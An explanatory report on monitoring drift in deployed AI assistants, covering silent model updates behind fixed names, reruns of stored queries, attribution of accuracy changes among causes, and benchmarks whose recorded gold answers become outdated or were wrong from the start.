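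The self-interest test had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and the test had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 3 percentage points. With reasoning off, and for Llama, the answers varied more and the smallest detectable shift was 6.5 to 11 points. Kaplan also found that results for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is a reason to repeat the runs on different days.

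Kaplan then deliberately changed the models by training them further on medical advice, some of it harmful. When 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen with reasoning on gave the desired answer to the self-interest questions 1.2 points less often than a version trained on correct advice alone, too small a difference to detect. With reasoning off, the same trained model gave the desired answer 30.4 points less often. A rerun therefore tests the system only under the settings it uses. If the shop tests its assistant with reasoning on and later switches reasoning off to save money, the earlier test is weak evidence of what outputs customers will get.

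In a preliminary run on seven kinds of disposition, the overall score did not change even though the scores for some of the seven clearly did. The shop's owner should likewise look at D for each topic as well as the average. Kaplan made all the changes on purpose, so these experiments show what a rerun can detect but not how often providers change the models they serve.

### Evidence from 2026 that served models change

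An owner who rents a model may not be able to learn from its provider whether the model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored what nine providers and seven hosting companies disclose about changes after release. All nine providers offer dated or versioned model names, but only two list which dated version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety evaluation. The study did not test whether the models' behaviour had changed. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence.

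Disclosure of this kind is technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall point to the hosting company Replicate, which identifies each deployment by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A customer who records the hash can later check that the deployment hasn't changed. With other services, customers have to infer changes by testing outputs, and the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage such tests.

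*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) is the most careful of the 2026 reruns and covers a full year. Facchini asked language models how much to invest in a start-up, varying the founder's name and university. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the same dated version of GPT-4.1, using the same prompts both times. The nine effects of interest, such as the extra money given to founders from elite universities, differed between the two years in a joint test (p = 0.005). The elite-university advantage, for example, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. None of the nine changes was individually significant once Facchini corrected for multiple tests and treated the founder's name as the unit of analysis.

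Facchini also repeated the test five weeks after the second round, which gives a baseline for ordinary variation. The elite advantage was then 0.38, almost the same as in September. For four of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the five weeks, but for three others the two were similar in size. This is good evidence that something changed behind a fixed name, although a single repeat measures ordinary variation only roughly. The provider could have replaced the model or changed how it runs, and Facchini has no record of which model name came back with the 2025 responses.

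More frequent tests can show when a change happened. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days, using the interfaces ordinary customers see. On 27 September the Mistral chatbot switched to a new interface version. The average length of its comments on presidential actions grew from 31 characters to 90, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Users could see little sign of the change at the time apart from a renamed option.

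Vasilyev usually got January 2026 as the knowledge cutoff from Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, but got August on six days. On those six days the model's comments averaged 82.5 characters, compared with 71.0 on 23 other days. Of the 475,020 ways to choose six days out of 29, fewer than one in 10,000 gives a difference that large. This test, which shuffles whole days, suggests that a different model or configuration was running on those six days. For another Anthropic model, Opus 5, Vasilyev found five days of unusually neutral scores. The evidence there is weaker because Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the data, although a comparison based on the release date of a newer model was also significant for 11 of 12 measures.

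A rerun can also mislead if the system has changed under the same version name. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used GPT-4o to judge another model's answers, and that model gradually came to favour whichever of 11 prompting strategies GPT-4o preferred. A "coupling" score measured how far preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks. The score averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu had requested the same dated version of GPT-4o through the same intermediary company both times, and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

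Liu could not confirm that GPT-4o had been updated, and that explanation became less convincing on 27 June, when five runs through a different access route again showed strong coupling, with an average of 1.254. Liu describes the new route in one place as a replication on the official service, but writes elsewhere that no such replication took place. The exact zeros are also suspicious, because they mean that two sets of strategy weights were identical, which is unlikely in a procedure that involves random choices. If GPT-4o's verdicts had failed to reach the program, the weights could have stayed at their starting values and produced exactly this result. A fault at the intermediary therefore seems at least as likely as an update to GPT-4o. An owner who sees a sudden change should read some of the raw outputs and try another access route before concluding that the model changed.

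### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

In the best-known rerun, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Whether a number is prime cannot change, so concept drift is impossible here. The questions were also the same on both dates, which rules out query shift. The change in accuracy must have come from the system or the test's scoring. This makes questions with permanent answers useful to any owner. If the shop includes some arithmetic problems among its stored queries, a change in the score on them cannot come from a new policy.

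Run-to-run variation cannot explain differences this large either. On another task, counting "happy numbers" (those that reach 1 when one repeatedly adds up the squares of their digits), 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. Kaplan notes that Chen and colleagues also queried the same version twice and got different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Even if that rate were several times higher for happy numbers, it would be far below 67.6%.

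Much of the difference came from how the models followed the prompts' instruction to think step by step. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's replies to the prime questions averaged 638 characters in March and about 4 in June, because the June version answered only yes or no. Without the instruction, its accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

The first version of the study led to a more dramatic claim because it tested only primes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argued in reply that when every question has the same correct answer, a test cannot distinguish skill from a habit of giving that answer. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost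 always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". Either habit scores about 50% on an even mix of primes and composites.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable. They argued that a model's capabilities come mainly from its long and expensive initial training, which the developer does not repeat. Later fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly, and can bring out or suppress what the model can already do. In a talk that October, they added that users now needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability out of the model.

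The balanced test in the revised study seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all the versions were equally bad, since GPT-4 in March scored 84.0%, well above 50%. The choice of composite numbers may explain this. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must also have recognised about 70% of the composites. Chen and colleagues drew these from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. A model could recognise those from the last digit alone and answer "prime" to everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts.

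Chen and colleagues inspected eight of the March answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one of the published examples lists the possible divisors without doing any of the divisions, so it remains unclear how well the March version tested for primes. The system's outputs certainly changed, but the size of the apparent decline depends heavily on the mix of questions. It was about 95 points on primes alone, 33 on the revised mix, and close to zero on the mix that Narayanan and Kapoor used.

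The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. For a programming task, the study counted an answer as correct only if the whole reply would run as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the June version of GPT-4 had started to add text around its code, so it failed this test whether or not the code worked. That would still be a real failure for a product that runs the code automatically. A lost capability and a change in formatting are both changes in Q_t, but a better prompt may be enough to correct the formatting.

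### Assistants that search the web

A rerun is harder to interpret if the assistant looks things up. Suppose the shop's assistant reads the return policy from the shop's website each time a customer asks. When the page changes on 1 June, the assistant's answer changes from "30 days" to "14 days" without any edit to the assistant. The rerun shows a large D, although the assistant is working as it should.

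If X is only the customer's message, both P_t(Y|X) and Q_t have changed. If X also includes the page, the only change is query shift. Either way, a simple alarm on D would go off every time the assistant correctly picked up a new fact.

The owner can save what the search tool returns with each query, to separate changes in the search results from changes in the model or its instructions. In June, the owner runs the stored queries once with the saved May pages and once with live search. Suppose repeating the same run on the same day changes 2% of answers. If 12% of the June answers differ from May's with live search but only 2% do with the saved pages, the model is behaving as before, and the other 10 percentage points come from changes in what it read. If 12% also differed with the saved pages, the cause would be in the model or its instructions.

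If the address of a saved page now holds different text, somebody has edited the page. If the old page is still there unchanged but the search tool returned a different one, the tool's ranking has probably changed, which is a system change if the tool is part of the system. Neither result shows whether the new answers are right. The assistant might have found another shop's policy, so the owner has to check the answers against the policy in force.

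The owner cannot separate these causes without seeing what the assistant reads. Vasilyev lists news found through web search as one possible reason chatbots' judgments of government policies might drift, but the chat interfaces did not allow a test with saved pages. The scores differed more between consecutive days than within a day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Vasilyev argues that one more day of news could hardly change the judgment of actions taken months or years earlier. The likelier cause is the new random order of the policy list each day, which made the prompts slightly different.

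### Dividing a fall in accuracy among its causes

Several causes often act at once. Suppose three things change at the shop in June. Return questions rise from 10% to 20% of traffic. The return period changes to 14 days, but the assistant still says 30. An update raises the assistant's accuracy on all other queries from 90% to 95%. Overall accuracy was 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 90%, or 91%, in May, and is 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, in June. The owner wants to know how much each change contributed to the 15-point fall.

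One approach is to apply the changes one at a time. If the correct answer changes first, accuracy falls from 91% to 81%, so the new policy accounts for 10 points. But if the mix changes first, accuracy rises from 91% to 92%, because the assistant still gets every return question right. When the correct answer then changes, it affects 20% of the traffic and accuracy falls from 92% to 72%. The same policy now accounts for 20 points. There are six possible orders:

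| Order in which the changes apply | Changed answers | Changed mix | Changed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, mix, system | −10 | −9 | +4 |
| Answers, system, mix | −10 | −9.5 | +4.5 |
| Mix, answers, system | −20 | +1 | +4 |
| Mix, system, answers | −20 | +1 | +4 |
| System, answers, mix | −10 | −9.5 | +4.5 |
| System, mix, answers | −20 | +0.5 | +4.5 |
| Average | −15 | −4.25 | +4.25 |

Every row adds up to −15, so the total gives no reason to prefer one order over another. The orders divide that total differently because the effect of each factor on accuracy depends on the state of the other two. For example, extra return questions raise accuracy while the assistant answers them correctly and lower it once the assistant gets them wrong.

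The average over all orders is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it for dividing the gains from cooperation among the contributors. The method treats all causes alike, the values add up to the total change, and a cause that never makes a difference has a value of zero. In this example, the value for changed answers is −15, which equals the total fall only because the mix and the update had opposite effects that cancel out.

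The average is a fair way to report what happened, but it does not predict how much a repair will change accuracy. If the owner corrects the return answer in June, accuracy rises by 20 points to 96%, because return questions now make up 20% of the traffic. If the owner reverses the update, accuracy falls by 4 points to 72%. To choose a repair, the owner should estimate the effect of changing one thing from the current situation.

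To calculate the whole table, the owner needs eight accuracies from two samples of queries, one from May and one from June. Both versions of the assistant answer every query, and the owner scores each output against the correct answers for both dates. Using individual queries avoids a weakness of grouping them by topic. If the "everything else" group starts to include harder questions, a calculation by topic would attribute the group's fall in accuracy to the system, although only the mix of queries has changed.

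This requires the old version of the assistant, which may no longer exist. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. If the owner saved the May outputs but cannot run the May version on June's queries, they can calculate only the three orders in which the system changes before the mix does. Across those three orders, the average effect of the changed answers is −13.3 points.

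The estimates also have sampling error. With 200 queries from each month, and assuming the update corrected some errors without introducing new ones, the estimated mix effect of −4.25 points has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effects of the answers and the system are easier to measure because each estimate comes from comparing results on the same queries. The owner can improve the mix estimate by counting return questions in the full logs, which doesn't require correct answers.

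The effect of changed answers is undefined for new kinds of question. If the shop starts a loyalty scheme in June, questions about it have no correct answer for May. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky dealt with a similar problem in 2023. Their method keeps the model fixed and measures the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes only on inputs common to both periods. It attributes the rest of the fall in performance to the mix, and separates harder inputs of a familiar kind from inputs that were rare or absent before. An owner who also changed the system would have to add a third factor.

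Other published methods divide the causes more finely than into changed answers and a changed mix of queries. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses Shapley values to divide a change in performance among the mechanisms that generate the data. To use it, the owner needs labels from both periods and has to know which variables influence which others.

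How often changed answers are the main cause depends on the application. Liu, Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift in the tabular datasets they examined. Many of their comparisons were between places, such as American states, so the result does not measure how often correct answers change over time. But it gives owners a reason not to assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, a condition that many methods for estimating accuracy without labels depend on.

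### When a broken pipeline looks like concept drift

Changed answers and a changed system can look the same if the data that reach the model are wrong. In an example from Leest and colleagues, a music streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. Then the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros. Many people with a recorded zero are now still active and likely to stay, so people with a recorded zero leave less often than before. As with the order values that switched from dollars to euros, this looks like concept drift to anyone who sees only the recorded data.

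Leest and colleagues tested what happens when a method assumes the wrong cause. They estimated a model's F1 score, a measure of performance from 0 to 1, by weighting old labelled cases more heavily if they resembled the new ones. This assumes that only the mix of customers has changed. When they simulated a real change in customers' activity, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When they simulated the failed match for half of the customers, it was off by 0.16. An owner who assumed that performance had not changed would have been off by only 0.09.

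The owner can look for such faults by comparing the values that reached the model with the original records. The shop would check a sample of orders for missing fields, outdated copies and changed currencies before relabelling anything. A fault's size is a poor guide to its importance. Leest and colleagues note that a model may barely need a whole group of missing columns but depend heavily on one value that arrives slightly late.

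### Remedies for each cause

If a fact such as the return period has changed, the simplest repair is to have the assistant read it from a page that the shop keeps up to date. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends this for policies that change often, because an operator can inspect and replace a document more easily than something a model learned in training. The paper also warns that an outdated document or a badly matched passage can make a wrong answer look well supported. The shop therefore needs someone to update the page on the day the policy changes and check that the assistant's answer has changed too.

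Some changed answers can't be looked up. A model that predicts whether parcels will arrive, for example, has to learn from outcomes after the change, and its owner should remove older examples that show the old relation or give them less weight. If the model still ranks parcels correctly from likely to unlikely but its percentages are too high, recalibrating the forecasts may be enough, for example by lowering them all to match recent deliveries.

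When the system has changed for the worse, the owner should undo the change or work around it. The owner can reverse a mistaken edit to the instructions in minutes, while a failed data pipeline needs repair. Retraining on the faulty data would teach the model to rely on the fault, and performance could fall again once engineers repaired the pipeline. If a provider has replaced the model, the owner can request an older dated version while it is still available, or rewrite the prompt for the new one. Before moving customers to any new version, the owner should run the stored queries on it and read the answers that differ. Abbas and colleagues recommend such regression tests because a new version can change behaviour the operator has already checked.

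A changed mix of queries may need no repair if the assistant answers each kind of question as accurately as before. The owner can confirm this by recalculating June's accuracy with May's proportions of each kind. If the new questions matter to customers, the shop can add information about those topics or pass the questions to staff. Reversing an update or relabelling old queries would not improve the answers to these new questions.

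Finding the cause can take days, and customers keep getting wrong answers in the meantime. Leest and colleagues mention switching to a fallback and warning the people who rely on the output. In the shop, the assistant could send customers who ask about returns to the policy page until the owner has found the fault. That protects them whether the policy or the assistant has changed, provided the page is up to date.

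## How recorded benchmark answers go out of date

A benchmark is a stored set of questions, each with a "gold answer" that software compares with a system's output. A gold answer records what was correct on the day somebody established it. If the correct answer later changes and nobody updates the gold answer, the benchmark marks a correct system wrong, just as an outdated judge does.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced the SelfAware benchmark, which includes a question about the world's most populous country. The recorded answer is China, but the correct answer is now India. A model that answers "India" therefore scores lower on this question than a model with older knowledge that answers "China".

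### How many answers are out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines five popular benchmarks for outdated gold answers. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, each with a supporting passage. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, and SelfAware tests whether a model recognises questions that have no answer.

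The researchers first picked out the time-sensitive questions, which have a verifiable answer that can change. They had the language model Qwen2.5-14B classify each question three times and used the majority result. To check the model, three people classified 150 of the questions by hand. Judged against their labels, the model identified all the time-sensitive questions and classified 90% of the 150 correctly.

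On 18 and 19 July 2025, their software searched the web for the current answer to each time-sensitive question. It tried Wikipedia first and found the answer there for only 22.3% of questions. For the rest, it split the question into smaller ones and searched Google up to 15 times, stopping once Qwen rated the evidence sufficient. Eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024 answered the same questions. A language model checked whether two answers stated the same fact.

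For question i, let gᵢ be the gold answer, rᵢ the answer retrieved from the web and oᵢ the model's output. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. With n time-sensitive questions, the three measures are

Dataset drift score = (1/n) Σ 1[gᵢ ≠ rᵢ]

Evaluation misleading rate = (1/n) Σ 1[oᵢ = rᵢ and oᵢ ≠ gᵢ]

Temporal alignment gap = (1/n) Σ (1[oᵢ = rᵢ] − 1[oᵢ = gᵢ])

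The drift score is the share of gold answers that differ from the web. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and is marked wrong. The gap is positive if the model matches the web more often than it matches the gold answers.

| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Time-sensitive | Published drift score | Outdated share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
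| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 251 | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 3,270 | 450 | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 7,830 | 798 | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 160 | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 276 | 28.26% | 3.2% |

The last column is the drift score multiplied by the time-sensitive share. A peer reviewer did this calculation and said the paper should have reported it, because the problem affects few questions in three of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that the bias should be measured on time-sensitive questions because it arises only there. The effect on overall TriviaQA scores is less than one point, which is small enough to ignore when comparing those scores but not when assessing how current a model's knowledge is.

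The misleading rate ranged from 7.56% to 24.06%. The highest figure was for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, where the model was marked wrong for giving a current answer on about 192 questions, or 2.5% of the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini also gained points for outdated answers, so replacing the gold answers with the retrieved ones would raise its score by only 1.3 points.

Outdated answers can also change how models rank. On the time-sensitive BoolQ questions, asked without their passages, Llama 3.1 8B matched 70.0% of the gold answers and Qwen2.5-14B matched 59.1%. Against the retrieved answers, Llama scored 57.6% and Qwen 63.8%. Across the whole benchmark, replacing the gold answers with the retrieved ones would raise Qwen's score by 2.4 points relative to Llama's, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

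### Two scores that conflict with the rest of the data

The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions, the two ends of the published range, are probably wrong. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the retrieved answer on 77.78% of the time-sensitive BoolQ questions. On 17.11% it agreed with the retrieved answer but not the gold answer, so it agreed with both on 60.67%. If an output agrees with both answers, they must agree with each other, so at most 39.33% of these gold answers can be outdated, compared with the published 63.78%.

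The published drift score for Natural Questions, 24.19%, is too low. GPT-4o-mini matched only the retrieved answer on 24.06% of questions and only the gold answer on 11.02%. The two answers disagree in all of these cases, so the score must be at least 35.08%.

This reasoning assumes that the language model judged matches consistently. It was right in 97% of the cases that people checked, so its mistakes could explain a difference of a few points but probably not 11 or 24. Both published scores are also identical, to two decimal places, to Jiang and colleagues' figures for how often Qwen2.5-14B matched the retrieved answers on the same two benchmarks. A copying error is the most likely explanation.

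The same calculation gives a lower limit of 29.8% for BoolQ, so between 30% and 39% of its time-sensitive gold answers disagree with the web. These make up 4% to 5% of the whole benchmark. For Natural Questions, the equivalent share is at least 3.6%. In every benchmark, more than a quarter of the time-sensitive gold answers disagree with the retrieved ones, so the paper's main conclusion still holds.

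### Mismatches without drift

A gold answer can disagree with the retrieved one even if the correct answer has not changed, for example because the search returned a wrong answer. Three annotators checked 105 retrieved answers and judged 89.52% of them accurate. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be between 82% and 94%. If 10.5% of retrieved answers are wrong and each of them creates a mismatch, about 30% of TriviaQA's answers really disagree, compared with its drift score of 37%.

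Retrieval errors can also hide drift, because the software may find the old answer on an old page. The software's instructions made this more likely by telling Qwen to accept evidence that was not the most recent, and to reject it for its age only if it was more than a decade out of date. A 2018 page listing China as the most populous country would have passed.

Question selection also adds some noise. The published accuracy figures imply that about one in six of the questions classified as time-sensitive were not, and a mismatch on one of those questions cannot be due to drift.

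The gold answer may also have been wrong from the start. Let s be the date somebody recorded the gold answer g, and let y_s and y_t be the correct answers then and now. The gold answer is out of date if g = y_s but y_s ≠ y_t, and it was wrong from the start if g ≠ y_s. The drift score compares g only with an estimate of y_t, so it cannot distinguish these cases. To do so, an evaluator also has to find y_s, for example from an archived copy of the page.

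It can be hard to tell an outdated answer from one that was always wrong, as in an example Jiang and colleagues gave their reviewer. BoolQ asks whether people have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British broadcaster's streaming service, and the gold answer is yes. They consider this outdated because viewers can now watch free with adverts or pay £5.99 a month to avoid them. But the passage they quote describes a separate paid service, ITV Hub+, which let subscribers watch without adverts, and does not mention a charge for the ordinary ITV Hub. If the ordinary service was also free when the answer was recorded, the gold answer was never right and the example is not drift.

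### Errors in a benchmark that cannot drift

The correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change, so any wrong gold answer in a mathematics benchmark was wrong from the start. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

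Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the result after the corrections of 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Comparing the old and new gold answers for the remaining 338 problems could give a "drift score" as high as 40%, even though no correct answer had changed. The score would be lower if some of the corrections changed only a problem's wording.

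Wrong gold answers also lower the highest score a system can get by answering correctly. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If all 19 had a wrong gold answer, a system that solved every problem would have scored 62%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the consultancy Digital Applied, relays a report from Epoch AI that all scores were higher on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. A rise after such a correction is evidence that the benchmark had errors, not that the models improved.

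The 42% figure shows that careful vetting by experts can leave many errors in place, so an evaluator should not assume that every gold answer was right when it was recorded. The figure doesn't carry over to TriviaQA or BoolQ, because checking a research-level answer can take an expert hours, while anyone can look up a trivia answer in minutes.

### Questions that come with a passage

In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues asked the BoolQ questions without the accompanying passages. When they repeated the test with the passages attached, seven of the eight models moved towards the gold answers. Qwen2.5-7B's alignment gap went from +2.67 points to −12.22, and Ministral 8B's fell by more than 20 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages pull models back to obsolete answers.

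But if the passage is part of the query and the correct answer is whatever the passage supports, the gold answer has not gone out of date, and the models that moved towards it were reading correctly. Jiang and colleagues note that BoolQ began as a test of reading comprehension. A model that ignored the passage and answered from memory would fail that test, even if its memory was up to date.

Their reading is right for a person who attaches an old document and wants to know what is true today. Whoever sets the test decides which standard applies and should state it in the prompt, for example with "according to the passage" or "as of today". Without such a phrase, a low score could come from outdated knowledge or from a different understanding of the question.

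The SelfAware benchmark took its answerable questions from three older collections. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), 1,487 of the 2,337 came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test from 2016. When those questions are asked without the passages that determined their answers, the answers can go out of date.

Because of this history, a benchmark's release date is also a poor guide to the age of its answers. SelfAware appeared in 2023, but the three collections it draws on date from 2016 to 2018. Jiang and colleagues describe newer benchmarks as less outdated, and SelfAware does have a low drift score. The other four benchmarks show no steady trend by release date. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA appeared five years apart, yet both have scores of about 37%. The subject of the questions probably matters more than their age, since office-holders change more often than the locations of cities.

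### Putting the date in the question

The simplest protection is to ask about a fixed date. "Which country had the largest population in January 2015?" has the same correct answer in every later year. *CRAG* (2024) uses a version of this design by storing the time of each query with the question. Its annotators recorded the answer that was right at that time, even for share prices that change by the second.

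Software can use a database that keeps its history to produce dated answers without hand labeling. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two dated copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and writes questions about the entries that are new or changed in the later one. It keeps a question only if the later copy contains exactly one answer. The recorded answer will be wrong if Wikidata was wrong or out of date when that copy was made.

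*StaleBench* (2026) uses Wikidata's record of the years in which each fact was valid to count outdated answers separately from other errors. An owner could do the same for the return period by storing "30 days, until 31 May" and "14 days, from 1 June". If an assistant answered in July, "30 days" would then count as outdated and "45 days" as another kind of error.

Scores on questions that specify a date are comparable from year to year because neither the questions nor the answers change. But as the questions age, the benchmark measures current knowledge less and less, since a model can answer every question about 2015 correctly without knowing anything about this year. Later models are also more likely to have seen the questions in training.

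### Expiry dates and scheduled relabelling

If benchmark questions must be about the present, the maintainers can give each gold answer a date by which someone must check it. FreshQA, the benchmark in *FreshLLMs* (2023), has 600 questions, each with an expected next review date. Its creators left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, because nobody could have kept those answers current.

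A review date is a forecast, and it can be too late. If the shop expected to review its policy in September, a gold answer with that review date would have been wrong from 1 June until the review. Setting earlier dates reduces the risk but takes more labour. An evaluator can also stop scoring a question once its date has passed, which takes no extra labour but changes the benchmark. The remaining questions will mostly have stable answers, and a model with old knowledge will do better on them.

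Software can do part of the relabelling. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of retrieving current answers to the 798 time-sensitive Natural Questions at $49.53, or about 6 cents each, nearly all of it for web searches. This excludes the computer that ran Qwen and any human checking. At the measured error rate, about 84 of the 798 new answers would be wrong. Copying them into the benchmark unchecked would replace outdated answers with new errors, so a person has to check at least the 280 or more that differ from the recorded answers.

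*Benchmarking Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation with Dynamic VQA Dataset* (2024) describes a way to keep Dyn-VQA, a set of questions about images, up to date. A language model compares each stored answer with fresh search results and decides only whether the answer needs updating, which is easier than supplying the new one. This saves people from checking every answer, but they won't catch the changes the model misses because they don't review the answers it passes.

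Relabelling will also reveal answers that were never right. *DeepFact* (2026) makes finding these errors the main purpose of maintenance and keeps auditing the gold answers, while other changing benchmarks mostly add or refresh questions. Each correction should record either the date the correct answer changed or that the original answer was wrong from the start. Otherwise, nobody can later tell how many corrections were due to concept drift.

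### Benchmarks that never stop changing

Some benchmarks replace their questions continually. *OKBench* (2025) reports that RealTime QA takes about 30 questions a week from news quizzes, so its gold answers are new when models are first tested on them. But with only 30 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and two weekly scores have to differ by about 20 points before the difference is convincing. Pooling a year's questions reduces the standard error to about 1 point, but the score then describes the whole year instead of a single week.

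These benchmarks also need someone to keep updating them. *OKBench* notes that StreamingQA, which covers 14 years of news, was not updated after publication, and that FreshQA relies on regular human intervention. *HalluLens* (2025) chose FreshQA over RealTime QA because its maintainers updated it more regularly. An evaluator should check when a "live" benchmark was last updated before treating it as current.

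Regular updates to a benchmark make scores from different years hard to compare. *FreshLLMs* advises researchers to use the latest version, as close as possible to its release date, which gives a fair score at the time of testing but not one that can be compared directly with earlier scores. FreshQA's maintainers can also move a question from "slow-changing" to "fast-changing", so even the score for a single category may cover different questions a year later.

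Evaluators can partly solve this problem by rescoring saved outputs. Suppose one model scored 80% on the 2025 version of a benchmark and a newer one scores 82% on the 2026 version, which has the same questions but updated gold answers. If the older model's saved outputs score 74% against the 2026 answers, the newer model is 8 points better at answering today's questions, rather than 2. Some of that lead comes only from its later training data, because the older model could not have known about changes after its own training. To remove that advantage, the evaluator can compare the models on only the questions whose correct answers stayed the same.
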